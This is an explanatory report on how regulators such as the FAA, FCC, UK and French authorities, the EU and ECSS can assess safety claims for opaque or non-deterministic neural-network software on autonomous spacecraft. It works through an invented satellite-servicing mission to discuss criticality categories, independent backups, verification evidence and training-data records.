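# How regulators can validate safety claims about autonomous space systems that use black-box or non-deterministic AI

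## What a space licence decides and why learned software makes it harder

A space licence is a government's permission to launch a rocket, bring a vehicle back to Earth or operate a satellite. Before granting one, the licensing body has to decide whether the operation is safe enough, and it relies mostly on material that the operator supplies. The central part of that material is the safety claims, which are checkable statements that the operator has prevented a named hazard or will keep the hazard below a stated level.

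For most of the history of spaceflight, engineers wrote onboard software as explicit rules, and people on the ground approved the risky steps. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains why operators now want more autonomy: satellite constellations have grown too large to manage by hand, spacecraft flying close together need quick decisions, and radio delays make it hard to steer from Earth. Some of the software taking over these decisions is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. The usual example is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose coefficients (the weights) come from automatic training.

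### Why states license private spaceflight

The legal basis for space licensing is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* of January 1967, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each member state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Under the article, the activities of private bodies "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The duty to supervise an activity for as long as it lasts matters a good deal for software, because an operator can replace software after launch.

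This responsibility is unusually broad. Under general international law, a state answers for a private company only in limited circumstances, such as when the company acts under its control. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (International Institute of Space Law, 2024) explains that Article VI removes that condition. Article VII deals separately with liability for damage, which it places on the launching state. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state pays for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but the claimant state has to prove fault for damage in orbit.

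Proving fault in orbit is already difficult because evidence is scarce, and the International Institute of Space Law working group expects learned software to make it harder. If an autonomous avoidance manoeuvre fails, either the operator or the software developer might be at fault. The group's members could not agree on which state should supervise when the operator, the developer and the servers are in different countries. One member argued for the developer's state, because it may be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that actually controls the spacecraft. If courts and claims commissions will struggle to assign fault after a collision, regulators must rely more on the checks they make before granting a licence.

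### What the licence protects

The licensing question can be narrow, as it is in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries. Under *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the FAA grants a safety approval if the applicant can fly "without jeopardizing public health and safety and safety of property". It reviews national security, foreign policy, the payload and environmental effects separately. A licence lasts at most five years, and the FAA can add conditions at any time. The licence authorises flight only as the applicant described it in the application, so a statement there about how the software behaves limits what the operator may do later.

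The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2022), written for the staff of its commercial space office, describes the licensing requirements as "focused on public safety, not mission assurance". The public here means people and property not involved in the licensed operation. A rocket that drops a customer's payload into an empty stretch of ocean has failed commercially, but it may not have endangered anyone. The FAA also doesn't aim for zero risk. The manual puts the agency's limits on individual and collective risk below 0.5% and 0.05%, respectively, of the annual risk that American pedestrians accept.

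Once a satellite is in orbit, the main risks are to other spacecraft and the orbital environment they share. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to act with "due regard" to the interests of other states, and to consult them before an activity that could cause harmful interference. American law divides oversight among agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio spectrum and attaches debris requirements to those licences (Mondaq, *Department Of Commerce Proposes 'Space Commerce Certification' Process*, 2026). The Department of Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth.

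Repairing or refuelling another satellite fits none of these categories well. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (SpacePolicyOnline.com, 2026) describes more than a decade of failed attempts to choose an agency for such missions. *Space Commerce Certification OSC Proposal March 2026* (Office of Space Commerce, 2026) lists satellite servicing among the activities whose regulation is uncertain. The office proposes to circulate one application among the agencies concerned and issue a certificate if they agree. It opened a pilot in August 2026, but according to *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (Mondaq, 2026), participation is voluntary, a pilot certificate has no direct legal effect, and operators still need their ordinary FAA and FCC licences. The United States has therefore not yet settled who should judge learned software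 for the kind of mission where it is most attractive.

### An invented servicing satellite

Suppose that a company wants to refuel an ageing communications satellite (the client). It builds a servicing satellite (the servicer) that will close the last 100 metres without a human in the loop. Two learned components do the work:

- The position estimator is a neural network that takes images from the servicer's camera and outputs the client's position and orientation relative to the servicer.
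- The guidance controller is a second, smaller network that takes those estimates and outputs thruster commands. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error over a great many simulated approaches, with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

The company freezes both networks before launch. The rest of the spacecraft is conventional, including a simple backup that can fire the thrusters to back away.

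The hazard is an unintended collision. If the servicer only fails to dock, the company and its customer lose money, and the licensing body has little reason to care. If the servicer hits the client hard enough to break something off, the fragments threaten satellites whose owners had no part in the contract. Hobbs and colleagues list collision debris and effects that spread across several orbital regions among the possible consequences of failed autonomy. The same small error in the estimator can lead to either a failed docking or a collision.

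### Opacity and non-determinism

People object that software like this is a black box and that it is non-deterministic, two complaints that are easily confused. A black box is a component whose outputs an observer can record, but nobody can tell from its design or code why it produced them. A non-deterministic component can give different outputs for the same input, whatever the cause.

A frozen neural network is usually deterministic but hard to interpret. Hobbs and colleagues describe trained network controllers as typically static and deterministic, producing the same action for identical observations. They also describe them as small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, but a network at the top of that range has about 1.3 million weights between its hidden layers alone (five grids of 512 by 512). An engineer can print all of those weights and still not know why the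 controller fired a particular thruster. Conversely, a route planner that tries random candidate paths can consist of a page of readable code and still return a different path on each run.

Non-determinism and opacity create different problems for the licensing body. If a network is non-deterministic, a successful test gives only limited assurance about the next run under the same conditions, and investigators may not be able to reproduce an error exactly by feeding the logged image back in. Even with a repeatable network, almost every image in flight is a new input, because sensor noise alone ensures that the servicer's camera will practically never record the same image twice. Because the network is opaque, nobody can work out by inspection how its answer will change between an image that engineers tested and one that differs slightly.

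One source of non-determinism in such a system is deliberate sampling. Some training methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation, produce a controller that assigns a probability to each possible action and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling helps during training because the controller tries more options. In flight, the designers can remove that source of randomness by having the controller always take the most probable action. The licensing body needs to know whether the controller will sample in flight.

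Variation caused by timing is harder to remove. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the behaviour of an autonomous spacecraft depends on timing, on the middleware that passes messages between programs, and on how sensors and actuators respond in practice. If an image reaches the estimator one cycle late, the controller acts on an old position. The servicer then moves differently from the previous run, even though each network still gives the same output for the same input.

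Parallel arithmetic has a similar effect at a smaller scale. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but some divide a long sum among parallel units and combine the parts in whatever order they finish. The resulting differences between runs are normally tiny, but they matter when two possible outputs are almost tied or when they build up over a long approach.

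Radiation is the source of non-determinism most specific to space. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory, and if that bit belongs to a weight, the network may give wrong outputs until the computer corrects or reloads the weight. Engineers can inject such faults on the ground to observe the effect. For the servicer, the company can remove the sampling and fix the order of the arithmetic, but it can only limit the effects of timing and radiation.

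### Learned AI and learning AI

The remaining source of changing behaviour is training that continues in operation. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* bases one of its main principles on the distinction between learned and learning AI. Learned AI is trained beforehand and stays static in the operating environment, so engineers can assess the finished product before anyone uses it, whereas learning AI continues to adapt while it operates. The FAA wrote the roadmap for aircraft, so it places no duty on satellite operators, but the distinction can be applied to satellites with little difficulty.

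The FAA expects learned AI to be assured during system design and validation, then monitored in service. A developer may collect operating data, retrain the system and deploy an update, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. This approach fails for learning AI, which keeps changing, because nobody can qualify every version. The assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as an open research topic and suggests that it may require new regulation, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

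The servicer's two networks are learned AI, and would still be if the company retrained the estimator on images from its first mission and uploaded new weights before the second. But the evidence behind the original licence would then be about a network no longer in use, which is a good reason to take the treaty's phrase "continuing supervision" seriously.

### Where ordinary software assurance breaks

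Conventional software assurance links each line of code to a requirement. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole vehicle, for example that the servicer must back away if it closes too fast. They derive from it a requirement for the guidance system, then one for a particular program, and then the code, perhaps a line that compares the measured closing speed with a limit. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction. Testers then run the program until they have exercised every branch, which here means at least one case above the limit and one below. A branch that no test reaches indicates a missing test or code that no requirement calls for.

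For a learned component, the chain of requirements breaks near the bottom. An engineer can easily require the estimator to report the client's position to within 5%, but can't write the next level down, which would have to specify in pixels what the client looks like from every angle and in every light. According to the FAA roadmap, the links between levels "are broken" because the trained network itself takes the place of the lowest-level requirements, so the designer cannot derive requirements that describe it. The network's weights do basic arithmetic, and a reviewer can't trace any of them to a purpose.

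Branch coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The program that runs a neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single image will exercise nearly all of it. Testers could report close to full coverage after one test and have learned almost nothing, since the behaviour that matters depends on the network's learned weights. They could instead count each node as a branch, because in a common design a node is off, with an output of zero, until its input passes a threshold. A network with six layers of 512 nodes has 3,072 of these branches, and the number of conceivable on-off patterns has more than 900 digits. Many of those patterns can never occur, but no test campaign will cover a meaningful share of the rest.

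Learned software also makes failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure. The FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a learned component's anomalous behaviour in advance.

Engineers can still apply conventional assurance to the processor and to the code that runs the network, provided they trace the code only as far as the network's definition. This lets the company show that the flight computer runs exactly the network that training produced, but not that the network is a good one.

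Verification means checking that a safety measure is properly implemented and works. Validation means checking that the measure itself is correct, complete and feasible. Suppose the servicer's backup triggers at a range of 20 metres. Engineers verify it by confirming that the thrusters fire at 20 metres. They validate it by asking whether 20 metres leaves enough room to stop, whether the rule also covers an approach from the side, and whether the thrusters have the power the rule assumes. In conventional software, much of the validation comes from the chain of requirements, because a designer can explain why each lower requirement satisfies the one above it. Designers cannot give this explanation for a learned component.

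The FAA nevertheless expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to remain adequate for learned AI. Those regulations require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, and neither requirement depends on how the software was written. The gap is in the guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* identified the same gap, stating that existing assurance practices do not cover the parts of machine learning in which behaviour comes from data.

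According to Hobbs and colleagues, traditional spacecraft testing concentrates on whether code runs correctly on the flight hardware, often with data recorded from an earlier simulation. With recorded data, a bad thruster command doesn't change the next image. A test can only expose a chain of compounding errors if each command changes what the sensors measure next. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a "trust gap", in which operators have not tested autonomous systems enough to trust them, and this lack of trust limits further testing. Their framework addresses controllers and leaves perception to future work, so it would help the company more with its guidance controller than with its position estimator.

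### Three safety claims

The company applies for permission to approach the client. It first defines an operating domain, the set of conditions in which it claims the system is safe: the last 100 metres, a client that is not tumbling, and no direct sunlight in the camera. It then makes three safety claims for that domain. The numbers in these claims are invented for this example.

1. The estimator's reported position is never wrong by more than 5% of the true distance to the client.
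2. As long as the first claim holds, the controller never issues a command that would raise the closing speed above 10 centimetres per second.
3. The chance of an unintended collision is below 1 in 1,000 per approach, with equipment faults included.

The first claim permits an error of five metres at the start of the approach and ten centimetres when the client is two metres away. The first two claims contain the word "never" and cover more possible inputs than anyone could test. The third is a probability, so enough representative trials could support it. It doesn't follow from the other two, because a late image, a flipped bit or a thruster stuck open could cause a collision even if both networks had met their claims in every ground test. To support all three, the company can offer the networks' development records, simulations and hardware tests, mathematical proofs, protection that overrides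 the networks during operation, flight trials, and the operating history of earlier missions.

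## What licensing rules ask about safety-critical software

The law a licensing body applies determines how much of this evidence it can require. The United States has a rule specifically about software in launch and reentry vehicles, section 450.141 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule is in Part 450, which contains the FAA's launch and reentry regulations. Older rules ran alongside Part 450 for five years, but the FAA (2026) announced in March that all its licensing now falls under Part 450.

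Section 450.141 doesn't apply directly to the servicer, because a launch licence covers the rocket and the servicer is its payload. The FAA does review payloads, and under the eCFR text the applicant must describe what the payload will do in orbit during its lifetime. But the FAA doesn't review what the FCC or the Department of Commerce regulates, and the required information doesn't include how the payload's software was developed or tested. Suppose, though, that a licensing body applied section 450.141 to the servicer as if it were a launch vehicle.

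### Which software counts

The regulatory section is short. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), an advisory circular with no legal force, explains one acceptable way to comply with it. The circular uses "must" for duties that come from the regulation. Anything it says an applicant "should" do can be done differently if the applicant justifies the change and the FAA approves.

An operator starts by identifying every piece of software or data that could endanger the public by working as intended, working in an unintended way or not working at all. The FAA calls each of these a computing system safety item. This includes a network's weights, because they are data. Both of the servicer's networks would be on the list, and so would the backup. The program that passes images to the estimator and the one that schedules the other programs would also be on it, because the FAA includes software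 that transmits safety data or schedules safety functions.

To find these items, engineers can use a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they take each function, ask how it could go wrong and follow the consequences upwards. They can also use a fault tree, in which they start with an unwanted event, such as a collision, and work down through its possible causes. In the servicer's tree, a collision might require two branches to occur together: the guidance controller drives the servicer towards the client, and the backup fails to stop it. If the backup could itself cause a collision by firing the wrong thruster, the tree needs a separate branch for that failure.

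The FAA's examples of software errors come from conventional programming, such as a division by zero, a sensor value stuck at one reading, or a task that runs at the wrong time. When a neural network that estimates position fails, it typically executes every instruction correctly but mistakes, for example, a shadow for the edge of a solar panel. The FAA's list also includes "wrong algorithm", and applicants should add errors specific to their systems, but neither helps an analyst predict which shadows the network will misread.

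### Severity and control

The operator then assigns each item a criticality level based on the severity of the hazard and the software's degree of control over it. The FAA offers a four-step severity scale that it adapted from a military standard. The top step, "catastrophic", covers the death or permanent total disability of a member of the public, and irreversible, significant environmental damage. A collision between two uncrewed satellites would injure nobody, so its place on the scale would depend on whether orbital debris counts as environmental damage. The circular doesn't settle that, so a licensing body that used the scale for satellites would need its own definition.

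The FAA accepts five ways of judging the degree of control. The simplest is to treat all software as if it were the most critical, which avoids the analysis but can mean a lot of unnecessary testing. An operator can also use a standard for flight termination systems, a NASA guidebook, or a count of the faults the system can tolerate. The fifth option, and the most useful for discussing autonomy, is the set of five software control categories in MIL-STD-882E, the American military's system safety standard. The right-hand column below applies these categories to the invented servicer.

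| Category | Meaning | Example on the servicer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent a mishap. | The guidance controller, if there is no backup |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a fault and intervene. The category also covers displays that call for immediate action by an operator. | The guidance controller, if an independent backup can back the servicer away in time |
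| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | The software issues commands that something else must complete, and several independent mechanisms protect against each hazard. | A controller that can only propose a thruster firing for a separate program to approve, with further backups behind it |
| 4. Influential | The software supplies safety-related information for decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap. | A program that reports long-term fuel trends to the ground |
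| 5. No safety impact | The software neither commands hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information. | A program that compresses photographs for publicity |

### How a backup changes the category

A program's category depends on the system around it, so the same guidance controller is autonomous on a servicer with no backup and semi-autonomous on one with a suitable backup.

According to the FAA, an operator can mitigate a software risk by reducing the severity of the outcome, by reducing the software's degree of control, or by validating and verifying that the software controls the hazard correctly. Approaching more slowly would reduce the severity a little. It is hard to show that the networks always control the servicer correctly. The operator can reduce their control by adding a mechanism that can override them, and if that mechanism is simple, engineers can check it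 with conventional methods.

The backup needs enough time to act. Suppose the servicer is closing at 10 centimetres per second, and the backup needs 15 seconds to detect a fault and open the thrusters. The servicer covers 1.5 metres in that time, or more if the faulty controller is accelerating it, and then it still has to brake. Inside the last 1.5 metres the backup can't prevent contact, so the controller is autonomous again for that part of the approach. An operator that describes its software as semi-autonomous should state the distances and speeds at which this is true. It might have to slow the final approach or make the backup detect faults faster.

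The backup also has to be independent. If it takes its range to the client from the learned position estimator, a ten-metre error in the estimator affects both the controller and the backup. A separate laser rangefinder would avoid this. Duplicating a unit doesn't help if the fault is in its design. The accidents in the FAA's circular include the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996, on which the primary and backup navigation systems shut down almost simultaneously from the same cause.

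Even an independent backup may not be enough. If an operator judges control by counting faults, a controller with one backup is "single fault tolerant", because a collision requires a controller fault and a second, independent fault. One example the FAA gives of an acceptable criterion is that catastrophic hazards must be dual fault tolerant to computing faults. If a licensing body adopted that criterion and treated a debris-producing collision as catastrophic, the company would need another layer of protection.

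The military standard's notes also associate the autonomous category with complex systems that have interacting parallel processors, and the semi-autonomous category with moderately complex systems that have no parallel processing. Neural networks often run on parallel hardware, so someone who reads the notes literally could keep the guidance controller in the top category regardless of its backup. The main definitions depend on whether something can intervene in time, which seems the better test, but an operator would be wise to agree on the interpretation with the licensing body early.

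### Why the partition needs its own test

An operator can leave software out of the safety process if it isolates that software from the safety items. For example, the program that compresses publicity photographs might run on the same computer as the backup. If the operator doesn't want to test the photograph program to the backup's standard, it can partition the computer, giving each program its own memory and share of processor time.

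The photograph program is then harmless only as long as the partition works. If a bug lets it overwrite the backup's memory or take all the processor time, the backup may not fire when the servicer needs it. The FAA therefore treats the partition itself as a safety requirement. The operator must verify it with testing appropriate to the most critical function on that hardware, which here is the backup. Testers would make the photograph program malfunction and check that the backup still responds on time.

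The same reasoning applies to the networks, although they are safety items themselves. If the company claims a lower level of control for them because of the backup, it has to show that the networks can't disable the backup. This would be easier to show if the backup ran on its own computer. The FAA recommends a standalone computer for safety-critical functions where practical, and one of its sample requirements for launch vehicles is that other software must not use the flight safety system's memory or processor.

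### Requirements for a network

The operator must write safety requirements for every safety item and ensure that the requirements are complete and correct. They are complete if they cover everything the item does that affects public safety, and correct if they specify exactly what the applicant intends and that intention is consistent with a safe mission. The FAA considers deficient requirements the largest single factor in the failure of software projects.

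An autonomous flight safety system, the onboard computer that decides whether to end a rocket's flight, shows how this works for conventional software. The computer calculates where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now, ignoring the atmosphere, and compares that point with a polygon drawn on the map. The FAA's sample requirements cover both steps and the polygon itself, which must be drawn to keep the consequences of any foreseeable failure below a set level. A reviewer can check every stage of the decision, even though no human needs to be involved in making it. Regulators can therefore already assess autonomous software, provided they can read its rules.

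The company can write equally clear requirements for the outputs of its networks, such as an error of no more than 5% from the estimator. It can't write such requirements in terms of pixels, but section 450.141 doesn't expressly demand them. The operator has to trace each safety requirement to its verification and validation evidence, and the FAA doesn't prescribe a technical method for doing so. A learned component can therefore comply even though its weights have no individual purpose, but only if the evidence is strong enough for its level of criticality.

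### Matching rigour to criticality

Section 450.141 requires the operator to develop and test each item using methods "appropriate for the level of criticality". More critical items need more rigorous methods, but the section doesn't state how rigorous. The FAA advises that the methods should leave little risk of a fault in the item, and it accepts the military standard's list of tasks for each level as one way to achieve this. For a learned component, most of the argument will be about whether the methods are appropriate.

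A few duties are more definite. If an item is safety-critical, a test team independent of the development organisation must take part in verification and validation. This is especially useful for a neural network, because the people who chose its training images may overlook the same conditions when they choose the test images. The development process must also:

- assign responsibility for each task and ensure that staff are trained for their roles;
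- prevent anyone from approving their own work;
- record the content of every released version;
- verify and validate the safety requirements for reused software and third-party products, which would include a network that the company bought ready-trained.

The FAA generally prefers testing to other forms of verification, but several of its suggested tests require engineers to know how the software divides up its inputs. In equivalence partitioning, testers group the inputs that a program should treat alike and try a few from each group. This works for the backup. If its code compares the range with 20 metres, then 25 and 30 metres belong to the same group, and testers can concentrate on values just above and below 20. Engineers could group camera images by sun angle, but they don't know where the network's boundaries are and have no guarantee that it treats two images in a group alike. Other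 methods on the FAA's list suit the network much better, including large numbers of randomised simulations, tests on flight-like hardware and deliberate fault injection.

Neither the circular nor section 450.141 uses the terms "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "neural network" or "non-deterministic". Some of the FAA's general recommendations fit learned software badly. The FAA recommends structuring critical code so that people can understand its decision logic. It also recommends security measures that prevent the code from modifying itself, which would be hard to reconcile with a component that keeps learning in flight. These are examples of good practice, and an applicant can depart from them without breaking the law.

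### What the applicant submits

The application must describe every safety item and its requirements, and document the development process. It must also include evidence that the operator followed the process and implemented each requirement. The FAA says evidence about the process usually consists of audit results, milestone results and the output of automated code checkers. For each requirement, the operator should submit the test plans, test outputs and analyses that show the item meets it.

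Under the eCFR text, the FAA may ask an applicant for additional products that allow the agency to conduct an independent safety analysis. The rule doesn't mention trained networks or test images, but a regulator could reasonably argue that it can't analyse a learned component independently without them.

An applicant that can't meet a requirement in the expected way may propose an alternative if it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that the alternative provides an equivalent level of safety. Section 450.141 allows this, so the company could offer evidence designed for neural networks in place of a conventional development record. The limits on risk to the public don't allow alternatives, so an operator that uses AI must still meet them.

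### The numerical limits

The FAA sets most of its numerical limits on harm to people. The main measure is the expected number of casualties. To calculate it, analysts multiply the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would be likely to kill or seriously injure, and add up the results. The limits below come from the eCFR as of June 2026 and apply separately to each launch and each reentry.

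| What the FAA limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected casualties among workers at neighbouring operations | 2 in 10,000 |
| Probability of casualty for any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability of casualty for any one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 |
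| Probability of disabling a critical asset, such as one important to national security | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 for a critical payload) |

An unlikely failure may add little to expected casualties even if it would be very harmful, so the FAA also limits conditional expected casualties, which analysts calculate by assuming the failure has happened. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of a failure that would cause 0.002 casualties on average. The expected casualties are 0.00004, which is within the limit of 0.0001. But the conditional figure of 0.002 exceeds the separate threshold of 0.001, so the operator must be able to abort the flight or satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability.

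If the conditional figure exceeds 0.01, the operator needs a highly reliable flight safety system. The part on board and any part on the ground must each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Engineers should therefore be 95% confident that each part works at least 999 times in 1,000. Showing this through trials alone would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, but the FAA allows engineers to combine testing with design and analysis.

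None of these figures is a permitted failure rate for software. The FAA defines hardware risk by the probability and consequence of a hazard. For computing systems, it replaces the probability with the system's contribution to causing or preventing the hazard. The circular describes software fault trees as non-quantitative because of software's "non-probabilistic nature". A valve may wear out at a measurable rate, but a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

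This only partly fits learned components. The estimator's errors also come from a fixed design, but they are spread over a huge range of images, and engineers can measure their rate in a sample. That rate is probably the most informative fact about the network, and section 450.141 doesn't require the company to report it. The rate is a poor guide to errors in flight, though, if the sample doesn't resemble what the camera will see. The FAA's approach at least prevents an operator from substituting a reassuring percentage for a sound development process.

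Part 450 requires an operator that relies on a flight hazard analysis to assess the likelihood of each hazard, including those from software operations. The operator must make any condition that may kill or seriously injure members of the public "extremely remote". For software, however, the rule refers to section 450.141, which has no scale of likelihood. In practice, the operator supports a claim of "extremely remote" with rigorous development and independent protection.

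### The FAA's proposals of late 2026

The FAA is revising Part 450, mostly to speed up licensing, and published five proposals in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026), the largest would reduce the paperwork for flight safety analysis. Applicants now describe six aspects of their methods each time the rules call for a description. Under the proposal, they would submit three of these only once, and the FAA would condense the others. The remaining proposals concern electronic applications, lightning, the size of hazard areas and the effects of distant blasts on buildings. None of the proposals, as described, would change the evidence operators must provide about software.

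One possible exception is that the package would give operators more flexibility to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). Legal 500's *FAA Proposes 5 Rules To Streamline Part 450 Commercial Space Licensing* (2026) describes the package in similar terms. None of the five proposals that ExecutiveGov lists appears to alter the "clearly and convincingly" test, though relaxing that test would matter a great deal for learned software.

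On 5 November the FAA announced three more proposals and a final rule making technical corrections. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, one proposal would allow operators to disable and reactivate flight abort during certain phases of a mission, and another would clarify when they must trigger it. The third would let them account for a spacecraft breaking up during an uncontrolled reentry. These don't concern software evidence either, but the first could affect software indirectly. If a rocket's guidance software counts as semi-autonomous only because the abort system can intervene, it becomes autonomous when the operator switches that system off, and the operator would then need stronger evidence about it for that phase.

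Comments on the November proposals are due by 9 December, and the law firm Wiley expects a "major regulatory overhaul" in 2027 (*Cleared For Takeoff*, 2026). That overhaul would be a natural opportunity to address learned software. The FAA (2024) set up an advisory committee to recommend changes to Part 450, and the committee's nine topics already included system safety and means of compliance.

### Rules for satellites in orbit

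Once the servicer has left the rocket, American regulators ask much less about its software. Under debris rules that the FCC adopted in 2020, an applicant for a satellite outside geostationary orbit must show that the satellite's chance of hitting an object 10 centimetres or larger is below 1 in 1,000 over its lifetime. Operators calculate this mainly from the satellite's orbit and size, so the figure barely depends on what steers it. Applicants must also disclose any planned operations close to another spacecraft and explain how they will limit the risk of collision and debris. Neither requirement mentions autonomy or AI. The FCC could ask about the networks when it reviews the plan for the approach, but it has no equivalent of section 450.141 to structure the answer. The Department of Commerce's pilot certificate for novel missions doesn't fill this gap and has no direct legal effect. In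 October 2025 the FCC began rewriting its satellite licensing rules to make approvals faster.

In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Authority licenses launches and satellite operations under the Space Industry Act 2018. Regulations that followed in 2021 require a launch operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its operation is safe enough. France also requires government authorisation, under its Space Operations Act of 2008, but its national space agency, CNES, checks the operator's technical file against a published technical regulation. The government revised that regulation in 2024 and added provisions on servicing in orbit.

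The European Union may soon have common rules under the EU Space Act, which is still a proposal. On 19 November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the member states. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* summarises the act's aims as safety (including the risk of collisions in orbit), the resilience of space systems, and sustainability. Neither that article nor *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), by the law firm WH Partners, mentions autonomous software or AI.

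One of the committee's amendments could still affect learned software. WH Partners reports that, under this amendment, certain applications would count as approved if the authority missed its deadline, subject to exceptions. An authority that has never assessed a neural network may need more time than the deadline allows, in which case the application could be approved before the assessment was finished. The FAA also has a deadline, normally 180 days from accepting an application, but describes it as a period in which to approve or deny the licence.

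An American servicing company with European customers would also have reason to follow the negotiations. The committee wants to recognise foreign rules as equivalent for only four years, with a single one-year extension, and only if European operators get access to the other country's market in return. On the day of the vote, officials from the FAA, the FCC and other American agencies met European diplomats in Brussels to oppose the proposal, according to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

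## Development records: data, training and configuration

An operator's development records describe how it built its software. For conventional code, a reviewer can read them alongside the program itself. The records for the servicer's position estimator matter more, because a reviewer can learn little from reading its weights. Those weights result from the training images, the training program and its settings, some random choices and a conversion to fit the flight computer, all of which people can inspect. With good records, a reviewer can judge whether the operator trained the network for the right conditions and tested it fairly, and whether the network on the spacecraft is the one it tested.

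### Europe's handbook and planned standard

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is probably the fullest guidance written specifically for space. Its publisher, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), is a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. According to an ECSS progress presentation, Airbus convened the working group, and the other members came from ESA, the French and German space agencies, Ariane Group and two software companies. Many of the people who wrote the advice therefore work for organisations that will have to follow it. This probably makes the advice practical, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an independent opinion on how much evidence is enough.

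The ECSS handbook is non-binding guidance. ECSS wrote it because its existing software quality rules suit deterministic control algorithms but not systems that learn. For now, each project has to define its own standards. ECSS (2023) called the draft it issued for public review a "qualification handbook", but dropped "qualification" from the published title.

A binding standard may follow. In a chart dated October 2025, ECSS (2025) lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine learning software engineering, verification and validation, as a new document "in production or planned", as did the chart that ECSS (2025) released that spring. Until the standard is published, even a company that follows the handbook closely has no European space standard for learned software to comply with. A licensing body that wants the handbook's records would have to request them under its own powers.

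The handbook also excludes the most critical software, which ECSS calls Category A. Software is in Category A if its failure could be catastrophic and no adequate safeguard exists. An adequate safeguard in hardware, software or operating procedure moves it to Category B, but any software in the safeguard is then Category A. ECSS gives a collision with the target during a rendezvous in orbit as an example of a catastrophic outcome. On that reading, the handbook covers the company's guidance controller only if the servicer has such a safeguard, and any software in the safeguard must meet the strictest rules for conventional code. ECSS calls this kind of safeguard a safety cage and advises against building one with more machine learning.

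### Where the images came from

ECSS recommends assessing the data before choosing a type of network. Engineers should know where each item came from and how it has been processed. They should also check for missing values, duplicates and bias, and protect the data from corruption. ECSS repeats a suggestion that projects hold a formal "data readiness review" at this point.

For the estimator, the company could draw on several kinds of image, each with its own weakness:

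- Real photographs of the client in orbit are the most representative, but the company is unlikely to have many at close range.
- Rendered images from a 3D model are unlimited in number, and the client's position in each is known exactly. They are only as good as the model, which may not show how the client's insulation has aged.
- Laboratory images show a mock-up through the real camera. They take a long time to produce, and lamps are an imperfect substitute for the sun.
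- Augmented images are altered copies of existing ones, for example with added noise. Careless alterations can introduce bias.

ECSS expects most projects to mix these kinds of data because real data are so scarce. It considers the differences between real data and high-fidelity simulator output to be generally very limited, "albeit hard to quantify". If nobody can quantify the difference, a licensing body has little reason to assume it is small. A test score on rendered images shows only how the system performs on rendered images until the company has compared them with real ones.

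The records also need to show where the labels came from. A label is the answer treated as correct for an image, in this case the client's position. If the laboratory instrument that supplies the labels has a constant error of two centimetres, the network will learn that error, and tests on images labelled by the same instrument won't reveal it. The company's first safety claim allows an error of ten centimetres when the client is two metres away, so the instrument's error would use up a fifth of that allowance.

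### Matching the data to the operating domain

ECSS recommends comparing the data, parameter by parameter, with the operating domain the company has already defined, and paying particular attention to worst cases and unusual combinations.

A reviewer can check how well the training images cover the approach by counting them. Suppose the company divides the approach into 10 bands of distance, 12 directions of sunlight and 20 views of the client, which makes 2,400 combinations. A set of 120,000 training images averages 50 per combination, even if several hundred combinations have none. The reviewer can find these gaps by listing the count for each combination in a spreadsheet, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

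The counts can also show that the company used too few images from the distances that matter most. If it spread its images evenly over the 100 metres, only 2% would show the client within the last two metres, where the estimator has to be most precise and the backup has the least time to act.

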